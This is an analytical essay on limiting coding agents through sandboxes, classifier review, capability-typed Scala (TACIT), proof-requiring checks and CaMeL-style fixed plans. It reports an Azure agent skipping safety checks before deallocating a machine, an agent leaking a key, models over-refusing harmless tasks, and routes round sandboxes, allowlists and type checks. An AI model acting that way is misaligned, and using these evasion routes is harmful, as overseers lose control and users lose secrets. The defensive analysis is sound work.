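An experiment that Anthropic reported in August is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

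The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people review badly, because it published the result to explain why it was making automated review the default. Still, the fall during a session is what one would expect from fatigue. Users are more critical of larger decisions. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests.

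### Limits that don't depend on the command

An operating-system sandbox restricts what a program can do while it runs, whatever the command that started it says. If an agent runs the `find` command from the table with `-delete`, the following happens:

1. The shell starts `find`, and the sandbox's restrictions apply to it and to any program it starts.
2. For each file it wants to delete, `find` sends a request to the operating system.
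3. The operating system checks whether the file is in a folder where the sandbox permits changes. If it isn't, the deletion fails.

The sandbox is still a filter, but it acts on requests to the operating system, where the file and the operation are explicit, so it doesn't have to interpret `-delete`. A Python program that tried to delete the same file would have to make a similar request and would get the same result. Garfinkel's advice to let the kernel do the work applies here too.

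Let P be the set of effects that the sandbox permits. If the sandbox works, then for every command c, while c runs:

exec(c) ⊆ P

The designer can then examine P instead of trying to predict every command. If P contains no dangerous effect, no command can cause one while running.

For a coding agent, P usually contains some dangerous operations. An agent that can edit a project can also delete every file in it. Git keeps a project's history in a folder called `.git` inside the project, so one command could erase both the files and the history needed to restore them, unless the sandbox protects that folder or another copy exists. Wickham's narrow tools avoid this because they never touch names that begin with a dot.

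Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files and write in the project folder. Commands can connect to the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks which site they are connecting to. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any key it can read, and one that can change any file could alter the system to escape the network restrictions.

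The same post claims that sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84 per cent in Anthropic's "internal usage", but it doesn't say how many people or sessions that covers, or over what period. The figure measures the drop in interruptions to the user rather than how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. Users elsewhere may also need more exceptions than Anthropic's own staff.

### Opening the sandbox for real work

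A sandbox that blocks everything outside the project folder also blocks much ordinary work. Wickham describes what an agent that uses R runs into, and each exception has its own risk:

| Task | What the user has to open | What the agent could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Start R | Writing to the folder for temporary files | Change other programs' temporary files, if they share the folder |
| Use installed packages | Reading the package folder | Read anything else stored there |
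| Install a package | Writing to the package folder, and a connection to the download site | Change code that the user later runs outside the sandbox |
| Read documentation or a GitHub issue | A connection to that site | Receive planted instructions, and possibly send data there |
| Use data from a database | A connection to the database, usually with a credential | Anything the credential permits |

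The sandbox restricts a command only while it runs, so the risk in the third row can outlast the session. An agent could alter a package today, and the altered code would run with all the user's permissions when the user loads the package tomorrow. The same is true of any script in the project folder that the user later runs outside the sandbox.

As with Railway's API, a list of permitted addresses often doesn't limit what the agent can do at each one. Anthropic learned this from a report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to function. A malicious file made the agent upload documents through that API to an attacker's account, and the proxy allowed it because the address was on the list. Anthropic now says that allowing a site grants access to every function the site offers. It fixed the flaw by having a proxy accept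 only requests with the token issued for that session. The failure was in the allowlist proxy, which Anthropic had built itself, while the well-tested isolation software in its products had been dependable.

A narrow interface can replace some of these exceptions. Anthropic's post on sandboxing describes how this works in the version of Claude Code that runs on its servers, where the agent has a shell but no GitHub token. To send code to GitHub, the agent contacts a proxy, using a credential that works only with that proxy. If the request passes its checks, including that it goes to the configured branch, the proxy attaches the real token. The agent can run any program inside the sandbox, but the proxy limits what it can change on GitHub.

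### Letting a model review what remains

Wickham's employer, Posit, combines the sandbox with a second language model in its coding assistant. Commands run in the sandbox, and if one fails, the second model reads the code and the conversation to decide whether the command is safe. This model can take the user's wishes into account. It might allow a forced push to GitHub if the user has asked for one, but it should block a command that would delete every file on the computer, even if the user asks for it.

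Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a similar feature, auto mode, in March. It became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August. Fixed rules allow actions such as reading files and editing the project, and a classifier model reviews most other actions, including shell commands. Auto mode ignores broad rules for interpreters, which would otherwise let commands skip the review.

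The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one then reconsiders them.

The 17 per cent miss rate comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports three tests:

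| Test set | Kind of error | Quick check alone | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full review therefore missed about nine of 52 actions. Those 52 weren't a random sample, because Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Even if they had been, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The slower check reduces false alarms, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught.

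In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to a forced push. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Its 11 per cent miss rate isn't comparable with the earlier 17 per cent, because the experiment used clearly dangerous commands, while many of the 52 earlier cases depended on what the user had agreed to. The result suggests that the classifier is much better than a tired person at noticing an obvious threat. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves.

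In another test, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch.

A classifier that relies on the user's wishes can also fail when an attacker deceives the user. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to give Claude Code a prompt that included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, a check against the user's wishes would have no basis for blocking it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment protect against this, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the connection.

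## TACIT: a programming language that limits what agent code can do

If a sandbox lets a coding agent read a password file and contact the company that runs its language model, the sandbox can't stop the agent from sending the passwords to that company.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*, try to rule out chosen effects like this one while still letting the agent write programs. Their system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), is an MCP server that accepts programs in a restricted form of Scala 3, a general-purpose language. It works as follows:

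1. The agent sends a program to a tool called `execute_scala`.
2. The compiler, which translates the program into a form the computer can run, checks which resources each part of it uses.
3. If the program uses a resource without holding a capability for it, the compiler rejects it. The agent reads the error and tries again. Nothing has run yet.
4. If the program compiles, TACIT runs it. The program can reach files, websites and other programs only through TACIT's library.

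Let A be the set of programs that the compiler accepts. The aim is that

for every program p in A: exec(p) ∩ D = ∅

This is the condition for a contract that is safe by construction, except that each request is now a whole program. The compiler reads the program's text, as the SQL filters read queries, but it also produces the code that runs, so no second program can interpret the text differently.

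The condition does not cover the agent's other tools, so the *TACIT* documentation on lampepfl's GitHub (as of March 2026) advises users to disable the agent's built-in shell, file and network tools.

### Capabilities that the compiler can track

Scala 3 has an experimental feature called capture checking, which records capabilities in types. A type describes what kind of value something is, such as a number or a piece of text, and the compiler works it out before the program runs. Here is a short program for TACIT:

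```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val log = access("/project/log.txt")
  val save = (text: String) => log.write(text)
  val shorten = (text: String) => text.take(100)
  save(shorten("All tests passed"))
}
```

The first line gives the code between the braces a capability for one folder. The second line uses that capability to make `log`, a capability for one file.

The function `save` writes text to that file. Its type is `String ->{log} Unit`, which means it takes text, returns no useful value and may use `log`. The names in braces are the function's capture set. The function `shorten` returns the first 100 characters of its input and has the type `String -> String`. It has no capture set because it uses no capabilities, which makes it a pure function in Scala's terminology. A pure function can compute a result but cannot write a file, contact a website or print to the screen.

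Where a program needs a function with capture set C, the compiler accepts a function f only if

captures(f) ⊆ C

If the program needs a pure function, C is empty, so the compiler accepts `shorten` and rejects `save`. According to Odersky and colleagues, systems that check capabilities only at run time cannot enforce this kind of purity.

Types also limit how long a program can keep a capability. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* describes a function that opens a log file, runs some code and closes the file. If that code returns a function that would write to the log later, the compiler rejects the code because the function's type still includes the logger. The same rule stops an agent from taking `log` out of the block above and using it in a later program.

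### One program that compiles and one that doesn't

TACIT uses pure functions to protect secrets. An operator marks paths as classified, and reading a file there returns a `Classified[String]`, a wrapper around the text. If the agent prints the wrapper, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user can see the contents through a separate channel. The agent can still transform the contents with `map`, which accepts only pure functions and applies them inside the wrapper.

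Suppose a user wants a summary of a confidential incident report. This program compiles:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val report = readClassified("/project/secrets/incident.txt")
  val request = report.map(text => s"Summarise this report: $text")
  val summary = chat(request)
  writeClassified("/project/secrets/summary.txt", summary)
}
```

The function inside `map` only adds text before the report, so it is pure. `chat` then sends the wrapped request to a second language model, which the operator trusts with secrets and may run on the company's own computers. The summary comes back wrapped too, so the agent that wrote the program never sees it or the report.

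The next program tries to copy the report into an ordinary file, which the agent could read afterwards:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val report = readClassified("/project/secrets/incident.txt")
  val outFile = access("/project/notes.txt")
  report.map(text => outFile.write(text))
}
```

The function inside `map` has the type `String ->{outFile} Unit`, but `map` needs a function with an empty capture set. The compiler reports that `outFile` can't flow into that set, so the program never runs.

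The compiler applies this rule wherever the file is. In one rejected program that Odersky and colleagues show, the output file was apparently in the secrets folder too, so the copy would have leaked nothing. The agent could have made the same copy with `writeClassified`, but only if it knew to use that function.

### Features that would hide a capability

Ordinary Scala has several features that would let a program get around these rules.

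A type cast tells the compiler to treat a value as if it had a different type. If an agent could cast `save` to `String -> Unit`, the type would no longer include `log`, so `map` would accept the function even though it would still write to the file.

Reflection lets a running program find code by name and call it. The compiler can't always tell in advance which code that will be, so it can't record the capabilities involved.

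Direct system access is the simplest way to get around capabilities. Scala programs can normally use Java's file and network libraries, which don't require a capability, so a function that wrote a file through one of them would look pure.

Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a compiler setting that forbids all three, as well as annotations that turn off checks. A program in this mode can use global library code only if someone compiled that code in safe mode too, or verified it another way and marked it `@assumeSafe`. VirtusLab, a Scala consultancy, points out that agent code must not be able to use this mark, because the agent could then approve its own code.

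A program in safe mode can't even print its result without a trusted library, so the library determines how useful the agent can be. Scala's documentation gives the example of a mail library that shows the user each message and sends it only if the user agrees. The agent can call this library but not the unrestricted mailer behind it.

Safe mode doesn't track exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, although they can carry information. Almost any operation can fail, so tracking every failure would be impractical. Instead, the program that runs untrusted code has to catch exceptions. TACIT hides the details of any exception raised inside `map`, which protects the secret but makes mistakes hard to notice. In one set of tests, the agent's instructions included a warning that a program with such a mistake would seem to succeed while the user saw nothing.

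In March 2026, TACIT didn't yet use the compiler's safe mode. According to lampepfl, it searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns, such as the name of Java's database library. This text denylist has the same weakness as the word lists for SQL. A later copy of the documentation, Glama's *TACIT*, lists a safe mode setting as on by default, but elsewhere describes the pattern search as the default and safe mode as an option. Operators should therefore turn safe mode on explicitly.

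### How much usefulness it costs

Odersky and colleagues conclude from two benchmarks that agents can write this kind of code with "no significant loss in task performance". In τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), an agent handles simulated customer service requests for an airline or a shop. The baseline agent called tools in the usual way, while the TACIT agent called the same operations from Scala programs. The researchers ran each task ten times. The second benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, consists of 300 real software problems from GitHub. The researchers tested OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on these problems both with its normal tools and with TACIT.

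| Model | Benchmark | Usual tools | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

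All six τ²-bench scores rose slightly. The researchers credit the typed results and the compiler's error messages, which give the model clearer information than raw data does.

However, τ²-bench hardly tested the restrictions. The operations the agent could call, such as `cancelReservation(reservationId: String)`, have no capabilities in their printed signatures and return ordinary data that the agent can read. The results show that these models can write typed Scala about as well as they can call tools. To measure how the restrictions affect performance, the researchers would have needed to compare restricted Scala with unrestricted Scala.

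SWE-bench Lite is a better test, since the agent had to read, search and edit files through TACIT. It solved 125 problems, compared with 130 for the baseline agent. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 6. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both agents worked on the same problems, but with results from only one model, we can't rule out a loss of several points.

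The restrictions mattered more in the researchers' adapted version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks. Emails, files and messages were classified, so the agent had to work with text it couldn't see. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53 per cent of the office tasks and 48 per cent of the Slack tasks, compared with 81 and 69 per cent for CaMeL, a defence that tracks data while a program runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT was somewhat behind on those two groups, slightly ahead in banking and far ahead in travel, where CaMeL completed only 1 per cent. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable, which is hard to reconcile with the 28-point gap on office tasks with o4-mini-high.

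The numbers therefore support "no significant loss" from writing typed programs in customer service tasks. They are inconclusive for coding, and they do not rule out a large loss for work with hidden data.

TACIT added little overhead on τ²-bench. Between 0.3 and 7.9 per cent of programs needed another attempt, usually only one. Some errors were unrelated to safety, such as when agents wrote "costs $50" in text where Scala gives the dollar sign a special meaning, so the program didn't compile. Checking a typical program takes less than a second once the compiler is running. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of code, and a new set of tools needs a few hundred more.

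### Security tests

To test security, the researchers gave agents a software project with a folder of keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, some of which contained ready-made code for reading the secrets. In 11 further tasks, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be someone entitled to them. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

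| Model | Secrets wrapped | Planted instructions resisted | Malicious users resisted | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 120 of 120 | 9 of 11 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Yes | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | No | 117 of 120 | 3 of 11 | 88.3% |

The wrapper helped most against malicious users, because the models already resisted nearly all the planted instructions. Sonnet's lower completion rate without the wrapper may come from the test itself, since Sonnet often ran out of time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack.

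The argument from types is stronger evidence than a perfect score in 131 trials, because it applies to any program the agent might write. But it holds only if TACIT has no bugs, and the trials barely tested this. The planted instructions were meant to persuade the model, and none of those described exploited a flaw in the compiler or library.

AgentDojo counted one of 1,926 attacks as successful. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but showed the user a planted review recommending another. The protection seems to have come mainly from hiding the planted text from the agent. Pure functions may not explain the low success rate, because the operations for sending money and email had no capabilities in their signatures, and the agent's instructions said that side effects inside `map` would run immediately.

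### What has to be trusted

The guarantee no longer depends on the model that writes the code, but it depends on several other things:

| What must work | What it has to get right |
|---|---|
| Compiler | Record every capability that a function uses |
| Runtime and operating system | Run the program as compiled |
| Library code marked safe | Have no hidden effects, since it can use the unsafe features |
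| Checks at run time | Keep programs within the permitted folders, hosts and commands |
| Second model and the user's channel | Keep the secrets they receive |
| Operator's settings | Classify the right files and grant only what the task needs |

Machine-checked proofs exist for the type system on which capture checking is based. Odersky and colleagues say a further argument would be needed to show that safe mode provides all its promised guarantees.

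One careless definition in the library can also undermine the guarantee. In lampepfl's example of adding a database capability, any code could call the constructor, so an agent could apparently have created its own capability. These constructors are private in the later documentation.

The type system can't determine which files are secret, so TACIT compares each path with a list of patterns. By default, the list includes `.ssh` and `.env`, two common places for keys. Because this is a denylist, TACIT treats a password in `notes.txt` as ordinary text unless someone adds that file to the list.

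The limits on websites have a more serious gap. A program requests network access by naming the hosts it wants. An operator can set an outer limit, but according to Glama's copy of the documentation, if nobody does, the only limit is the list in the agent's own program. The library also has a function that sends classified text to a permitted host. As documented, an agent following a planted instruction could name the attacker's server and send it a secret. The program would compile even if capture checking worked correctly, because the library's author provided this function as an approved way to send classified text.

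External commands are another way for an agent to escape TACIT's limits, because the compiler doesn't check the programs they start. The sample settings permit `scala`, so an agent that can write files could write an unrestricted Scala program and run it. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific safe commands and adding an operating-system sandbox. But one of their examples of a safe command is `sbt`, a build tool that runs code from the project.

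The guarantee also covers only the effects that the types describe. The wrapper protects a secret from disclosure but not from damage, so by default an agent can overwrite a classified file, such as the one that lists who may log in to a computer. An agent could also reveal a little about a secret by making a program run longer when the secret has a certain property.

### What types can't decide

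The airline benchmark includes `sendCertificate(userId: String, amount: Int)`, which gives a passenger credit. The compiler can confirm that the amount is a whole number, but not that the passenger deserves 50 dollars, because that depends on the airline's rules and what happened to the flight. A program that cancels the wrong person's reservation also compiles. Odersky and colleagues don't aim to prevent such mistakes.

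Similarly, types can keep classified text out of an email and limit which part of a program may send one, but they can't be used to judge whether it is wise to announce that a service is working again before an engineer has confirmed it. The library can prompt a person to approve the message, but the decision then depends on that person's judgement.

### Requiring proof of five checks

Types can, however, require a program to complete certain steps before a dangerous operation. Microsoft describes a case where this would have helped. Its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs systems on the company's cloud, had instructions to deallocate virtual machines (shut them down and release their hardware) after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent went ahead with the deallocation based on its memory of a similar situation in which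 it had been safe.

There was no attacker, and the agent had permission to deallocate the machine. Microsoft calls the failure "Right authority, wrong action". Its production system now requires a person to approve every change and blocks deletions. It is also building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is, but calls this the least settled part of its design.

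*Can Rust Make Unsafe AI Agent Actions Unrepresentable?* explains how to express such a requirement in the types of the programming language Rust. The dangerous function accepts only a value that an earlier step creates. For example, a function that saves information permanently accepts only an `AdmittedWrite`, and only the function that checks the agent's proposal can create one. If a programmer forgets the check, the program doesn't compile.

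The same method works in Scala. Microsoft doesn't name its five checks, so the ones in this sketch are invented:

```scala
def checkLogs(vm: VmId): Option[LogsQuiet]

def deallocate(vm: VmId, idle: Idle, backup: BackedUp,
  alone: NoDependents, logs: LogsQuiet, owner: OwnerAgrees): Unit
```

`checkLogs` returns either a `LogsQuiet` value, which serves as proof that the check passed, or nothing. The other four checks work the same way, and `deallocate` needs all five proofs. The agent could write:

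```scala
for
  idle   <- checkIdle(vm)
  backup <- checkBackup(vm)
  alone  <- checkDependents(vm)
  logs   <- checkLogs(vm)
  owner  <- checkOwner(vm)
do deallocate(vm, idle, backup, alone, logs, owner)
```

The program moves to the next line only if the current check returns a proof. If the logging service fails after the third check, `checkLogs` returns nothing and the program never reaches `deallocate`. If the agent calls `deallocate` with only three proofs, the compiler rejects the program. The agent can't use its memory of an earlier case as a proof, because no function turns a memory into a `LogsQuiet`.

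This works only if the agent can't make a proof itself. The constructors must be private, and the language must exclude casts and reflection, as safe mode does. Ordinary Scala also lets a program pass `null`, an empty reference, in place of most objects, so TACIT turns on a compiler option that prevents this.

Some of the checking still has to happen at run time. Each proof should record which machine it belongs to, and `deallocate` should compare them. Otherwise, the agent could use one machine's proofs to shut down another. Proofs can also go out of date. TACIT can keep values between programs in a session, so a proof from Monday would still have the right type on Friday, when someone might be using the machine again. `deallocate` could reject proofs more than a minute old. If a check contains an error, the compiler will enforce the wrong rule.

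As at Railway, the restriction would fail if the agent had another way to perform the same operation. Microsoft recently closed such a gap, which had let an agent use one tool to carry out an action blocked in another.

A single tool, `deallocate_if_safe(vm)`, would often be simpler. Its handler would run all five checks, much as the handler for `refund_order` looks up the price, and the agent would never handle proofs. Separate proofs are more useful when the agent has work to do between checks, such as finding the machine's owner and waiting for a reply. With either design, the agent can't deallocate a machine while the logging service is down, so an engineer who urgently wants that done has to do it without the agent.

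## Permitted actions that combine into a data leak

The five proofs in the Azure sketch protect one operation known to be dangerous. An agent can also do harm by combining operations that are each harmless on their own, so there is no obvious call to protect.

### A configuration file with a key in it

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind. A developer asks a coding agent to set up a new project by copying `.env`, a configuration file, from another project, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The agent copies the file with one tool and runs `git push` through another. If `.env` contains a private key for a cloud service, anyone who can read the published project can use the key.

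Nobody attacked the agent. The developer asked for both actions, and both tools did what their descriptions promised.

The Brown University researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, even though they had made the agent aware of the key. They don't say how many sessions they ran, so we know the leak can happen but not how often.

### Rules that change from call to call

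Their prototype gives each tool call its own rules:

1. Before anyone uses a tool, a program analyses its code and lists the effects it could have, such as writing files or sending data over the network.
2. The tool's developer wraps each of these effects in a small sandbox, which receives its rules as an argument of the call. The analysis confirms that no effect lacks a sandbox and that no code alters the rules.
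3. When the agent requests a call, software on the user's side compares the list of effects with the current policy. It either refuses the call or sends it on with rules for the sandboxes.
4. The sandboxes check details that are known only at run time, such as the path of a file.

If `.env` contains a key, the rules for the second call can block network access or hide the file from git. Hiding the file still lets git push the rest of the project, but it works only if no earlier call has committed `.env`. Git keeps a copy of every committed file, and `git push` would send that copy.

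Adam and colleagues compared defences by recording the agent's sessions and replaying them under each one. They used three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one of the other two scenarios, the agent saved a key in the wrong folder, and in the last, a tool secretly sent out usage statistics.

| Defence | Push without a key | Push with a key | Correct decisions in all scenarios |
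|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed | 3 of 6 |
| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | Allowed | Allowed | 3 of 6 |
| Code analysis alone | Allowed | Blocked | 5 of 6 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | Allowed | Blocked | 6 of 6 |

Code analysis alone matched the full prototype on the two pushes, but only because it refused every shell command once the key was present. The evaluation also covered only six decisions, and the researchers report no speed measurements.

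A bigger limitation is that the policies came from an "oracle", a stand-in that supplies the right policy just before each call. In the harmful version, the oracle's policy already accounted for the key in the project and the need to keep it on the computer. The experiment therefore tested whether the prototype could enforce a correct policy. A real system would first have to work out that policy, which is the harder part of this case.

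### Why checking each call is not enough

Let D again be the set of dangerous effects, which here includes a stranger obtaining the key. Let r₁ be the request to copy the file, r₂ the request to publish the project, and s₀ the state of the computer before either one. Then

exec(r₁, s₀) ∩ D = ∅

exec(r₂, s₀) ∩ D = ∅

exec(r₁ then r₂, s₀) ∩ D ≠ ∅

Copying the file (r₁) keeps the key on the developer's computer, and publishing the project (r₂) in its starting state, s₀, would reveal nothing secret. But r₂ runs in s₁, the state after r₁, when the key is in the project folder.

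To rule out dangerous sequences, a designer needs a stronger condition:

for every r in R, and every state s that accepted requests can produce: exec(r, s) ∩ D = ∅

If this holds, every step of every sequence is harmless in the state where it starts. Limits on totals also fit this condition if the state includes the running total.

Suppose a developer replaces the shell with a narrow contract of two tools, `copy_config(source, target)` and `publish(project)`. If projects initially contain no keys, a server that offers only one of these tools is safe by construction against leaking a key. An agent with both tools can leak the key as easily as it could with the shell, by copying a config that contains the key into a project and then publishing the project. Adding a tool can therefore make a safe contract unsafe even if the existing tools don't change.

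Checking tools in pairs soon becomes impractical. Forty tools make 1,600 ordered pairs, counting a tool followed by itself, and checking pairs can miss leaks that take three steps. It is easier to choose a condition that makes `publish` safe, such as "no project folder contains a working key", and check that every tool keeps it true. `copy_config` doesn't, but its handler could copy the names of the settings and leave the secret values blank. The developer would then have to enter the key by hand before the new project would run.

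A filter that checks each call separately can't distinguish the two pushes, because the command `git push` is the same whether or not the folder contains a key. Such a filter also couldn't distinguish a second refund from the first.

The filter could instead remember earlier calls, as one that uses Dogwood does. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) expresses rules about combinations in a logic language. For example, a rule may let an agent use the network to look up the weather, but not after it has read sensitive files. The full set of rules judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, and accuracy fell substantially without the rules on combinations and on whether a tool's effects conformed to expectations. The test was small, and the researchers were evaluating their own system. The network rule also blocks harmless actions, such as publishing a project after reading a key that has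 nothing to do with it.

### Taking away one of the powers

The leak requires an agent that can both read the key and send data out. Removing either ability prevents the leak and takes little labelling work, because nobody has to track individual files.

Removing the agent's network access may not prevent the leak. The agent can't run `git push`, but it can still copy the key into the folder, and a developer who doesn't notice the key will publish it when they run the command themselves. Allowing a short list of sites doesn't help either, because GitHub would have to be on the list.

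Removing access to other projects' configuration files protects the key better, but it stops the agent from carrying out the first of the developer's two requests. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off blanket restrictions quickly because they interfere with work, but they didn't measure how many tasks such restrictions would block.

A company could split the powers between two agents, one that reads private files and one that publishes. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, explains how this split can fail. In his model, one agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads. He treats a direct message channel as two-way, because even a reply can carry data or instructions. If the first agent copies `.env` into a folder that the second one publishes, the file still leaks, even though each agent's permissions look fine when reviewed separately.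 Parisel's model identifies combinations to investigate, but it doesn't establish that data actually flows between the agents.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

Another response is to decide on the agent's actions before it reads any text that an attacker could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents on the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has taken it in, must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

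In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls as soon as it has the user's request. If the user says "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the list has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's text.

Stricter patterns limit what can pass from untrusted text to the rest of the system. For instance, a program can find this month's invoices by giving each file to a separate model that has no tools and may only answer yes or no. Text in a malicious file can make the model count that file as an invoice, but it can't affect how the program treats any other file.

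A fixed plan would not have protected the key in the Brown case, because the developer asked the agent both to copy the file and to publish the project. If the instruction to copy `.env` had instead been planted in the project's documentation, a fixed plan would have helped, because it would not have included that step.

Even that protection depends on how much each planned tool can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. If a planted instruction can still influence the commands' arguments, the assistant may find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

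The paper discusses how much usefulness each design loses but doesn't measure it. An email assistant should lose little, according to the paper, because its choice of actions rarely depends on what the messages say. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can't use one result to decide whether it needs another query. In the paper's safest design for a coding agent, the agent sees outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with no explanations or examples.

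### CaMeL: a fixed plan with labelled data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds data tracking to a fixed plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him when the meeting is. This program is adapted from an example that Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give in *CaMeLoT*:

```python
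chat = read_channel("general")
address = ask_model("Find Bob's address", chat)
send_message(address, "We meet at three")
```

CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A language model called the planner receives the user's request and writes the program. It never sees the contents of the channel.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It calls `read_channel` and stores the result in `chat`.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the chat and returns an address. A planted instruction can make it return the wrong address but can't add a line to the program.
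4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions, so `address` counts as untrusted, like the chat it came from.
5. Before `send_message` runs, a policy checks the arguments and their labels. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses the call.

The CaMeL paper calls the labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data and don't grant access. The policies are ordinary Python functions that run at each tool call, whereas TACIT's capture checking happens before the program starts.

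Labels could distinguish the two pushes in the Brown case. The key's label would name the developer as its only reader, and the copy would inherit that label. A publishing policy could then require that everyone who can see the project be allowed to read everything in it. That policy would block a project containing the key and allow one without it, even later in the same session.

For this to work, the labels have to be saved to disk with the data. CaMeL's interpreter labels the values in its own program, but git reads files directly. The copying tool would have to store the label with the file, and the publishing tool would have to look up the label of every file it sends. If the agent copied `.env` with a shell command that didn't preserve labels, the copy would have none.

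### What the fixed plan costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL with no data policies, so their results give the cost of the fixed plan alone. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents and added an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work. These are the shares of the 97 tasks completed with no attack:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
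|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension of CaMeL, also controls how agents pass data to each other. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks with no refusals, it completed 91.1 per cent without CaMeL and 84.4 per cent with either version.

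GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about half or more of their completed tasks, while the two newest models lost much less. The pattern is less clear on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, where GPT-5.5 lost about 5 percentage points and Fable 5 about 21 with CaMeL in each agent. The large reported losses are more credible because Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, co-wrote the paper.

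Most failures happened because the need for another action became clear only after a tool had returned its result, when it was too late to change the program. Some programs also used the wrong data. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find readings for the requested machine or dates, so it returned readings for a similar machine or similar dates. The orchestrator's prewritten program then used them without detecting the substitution.

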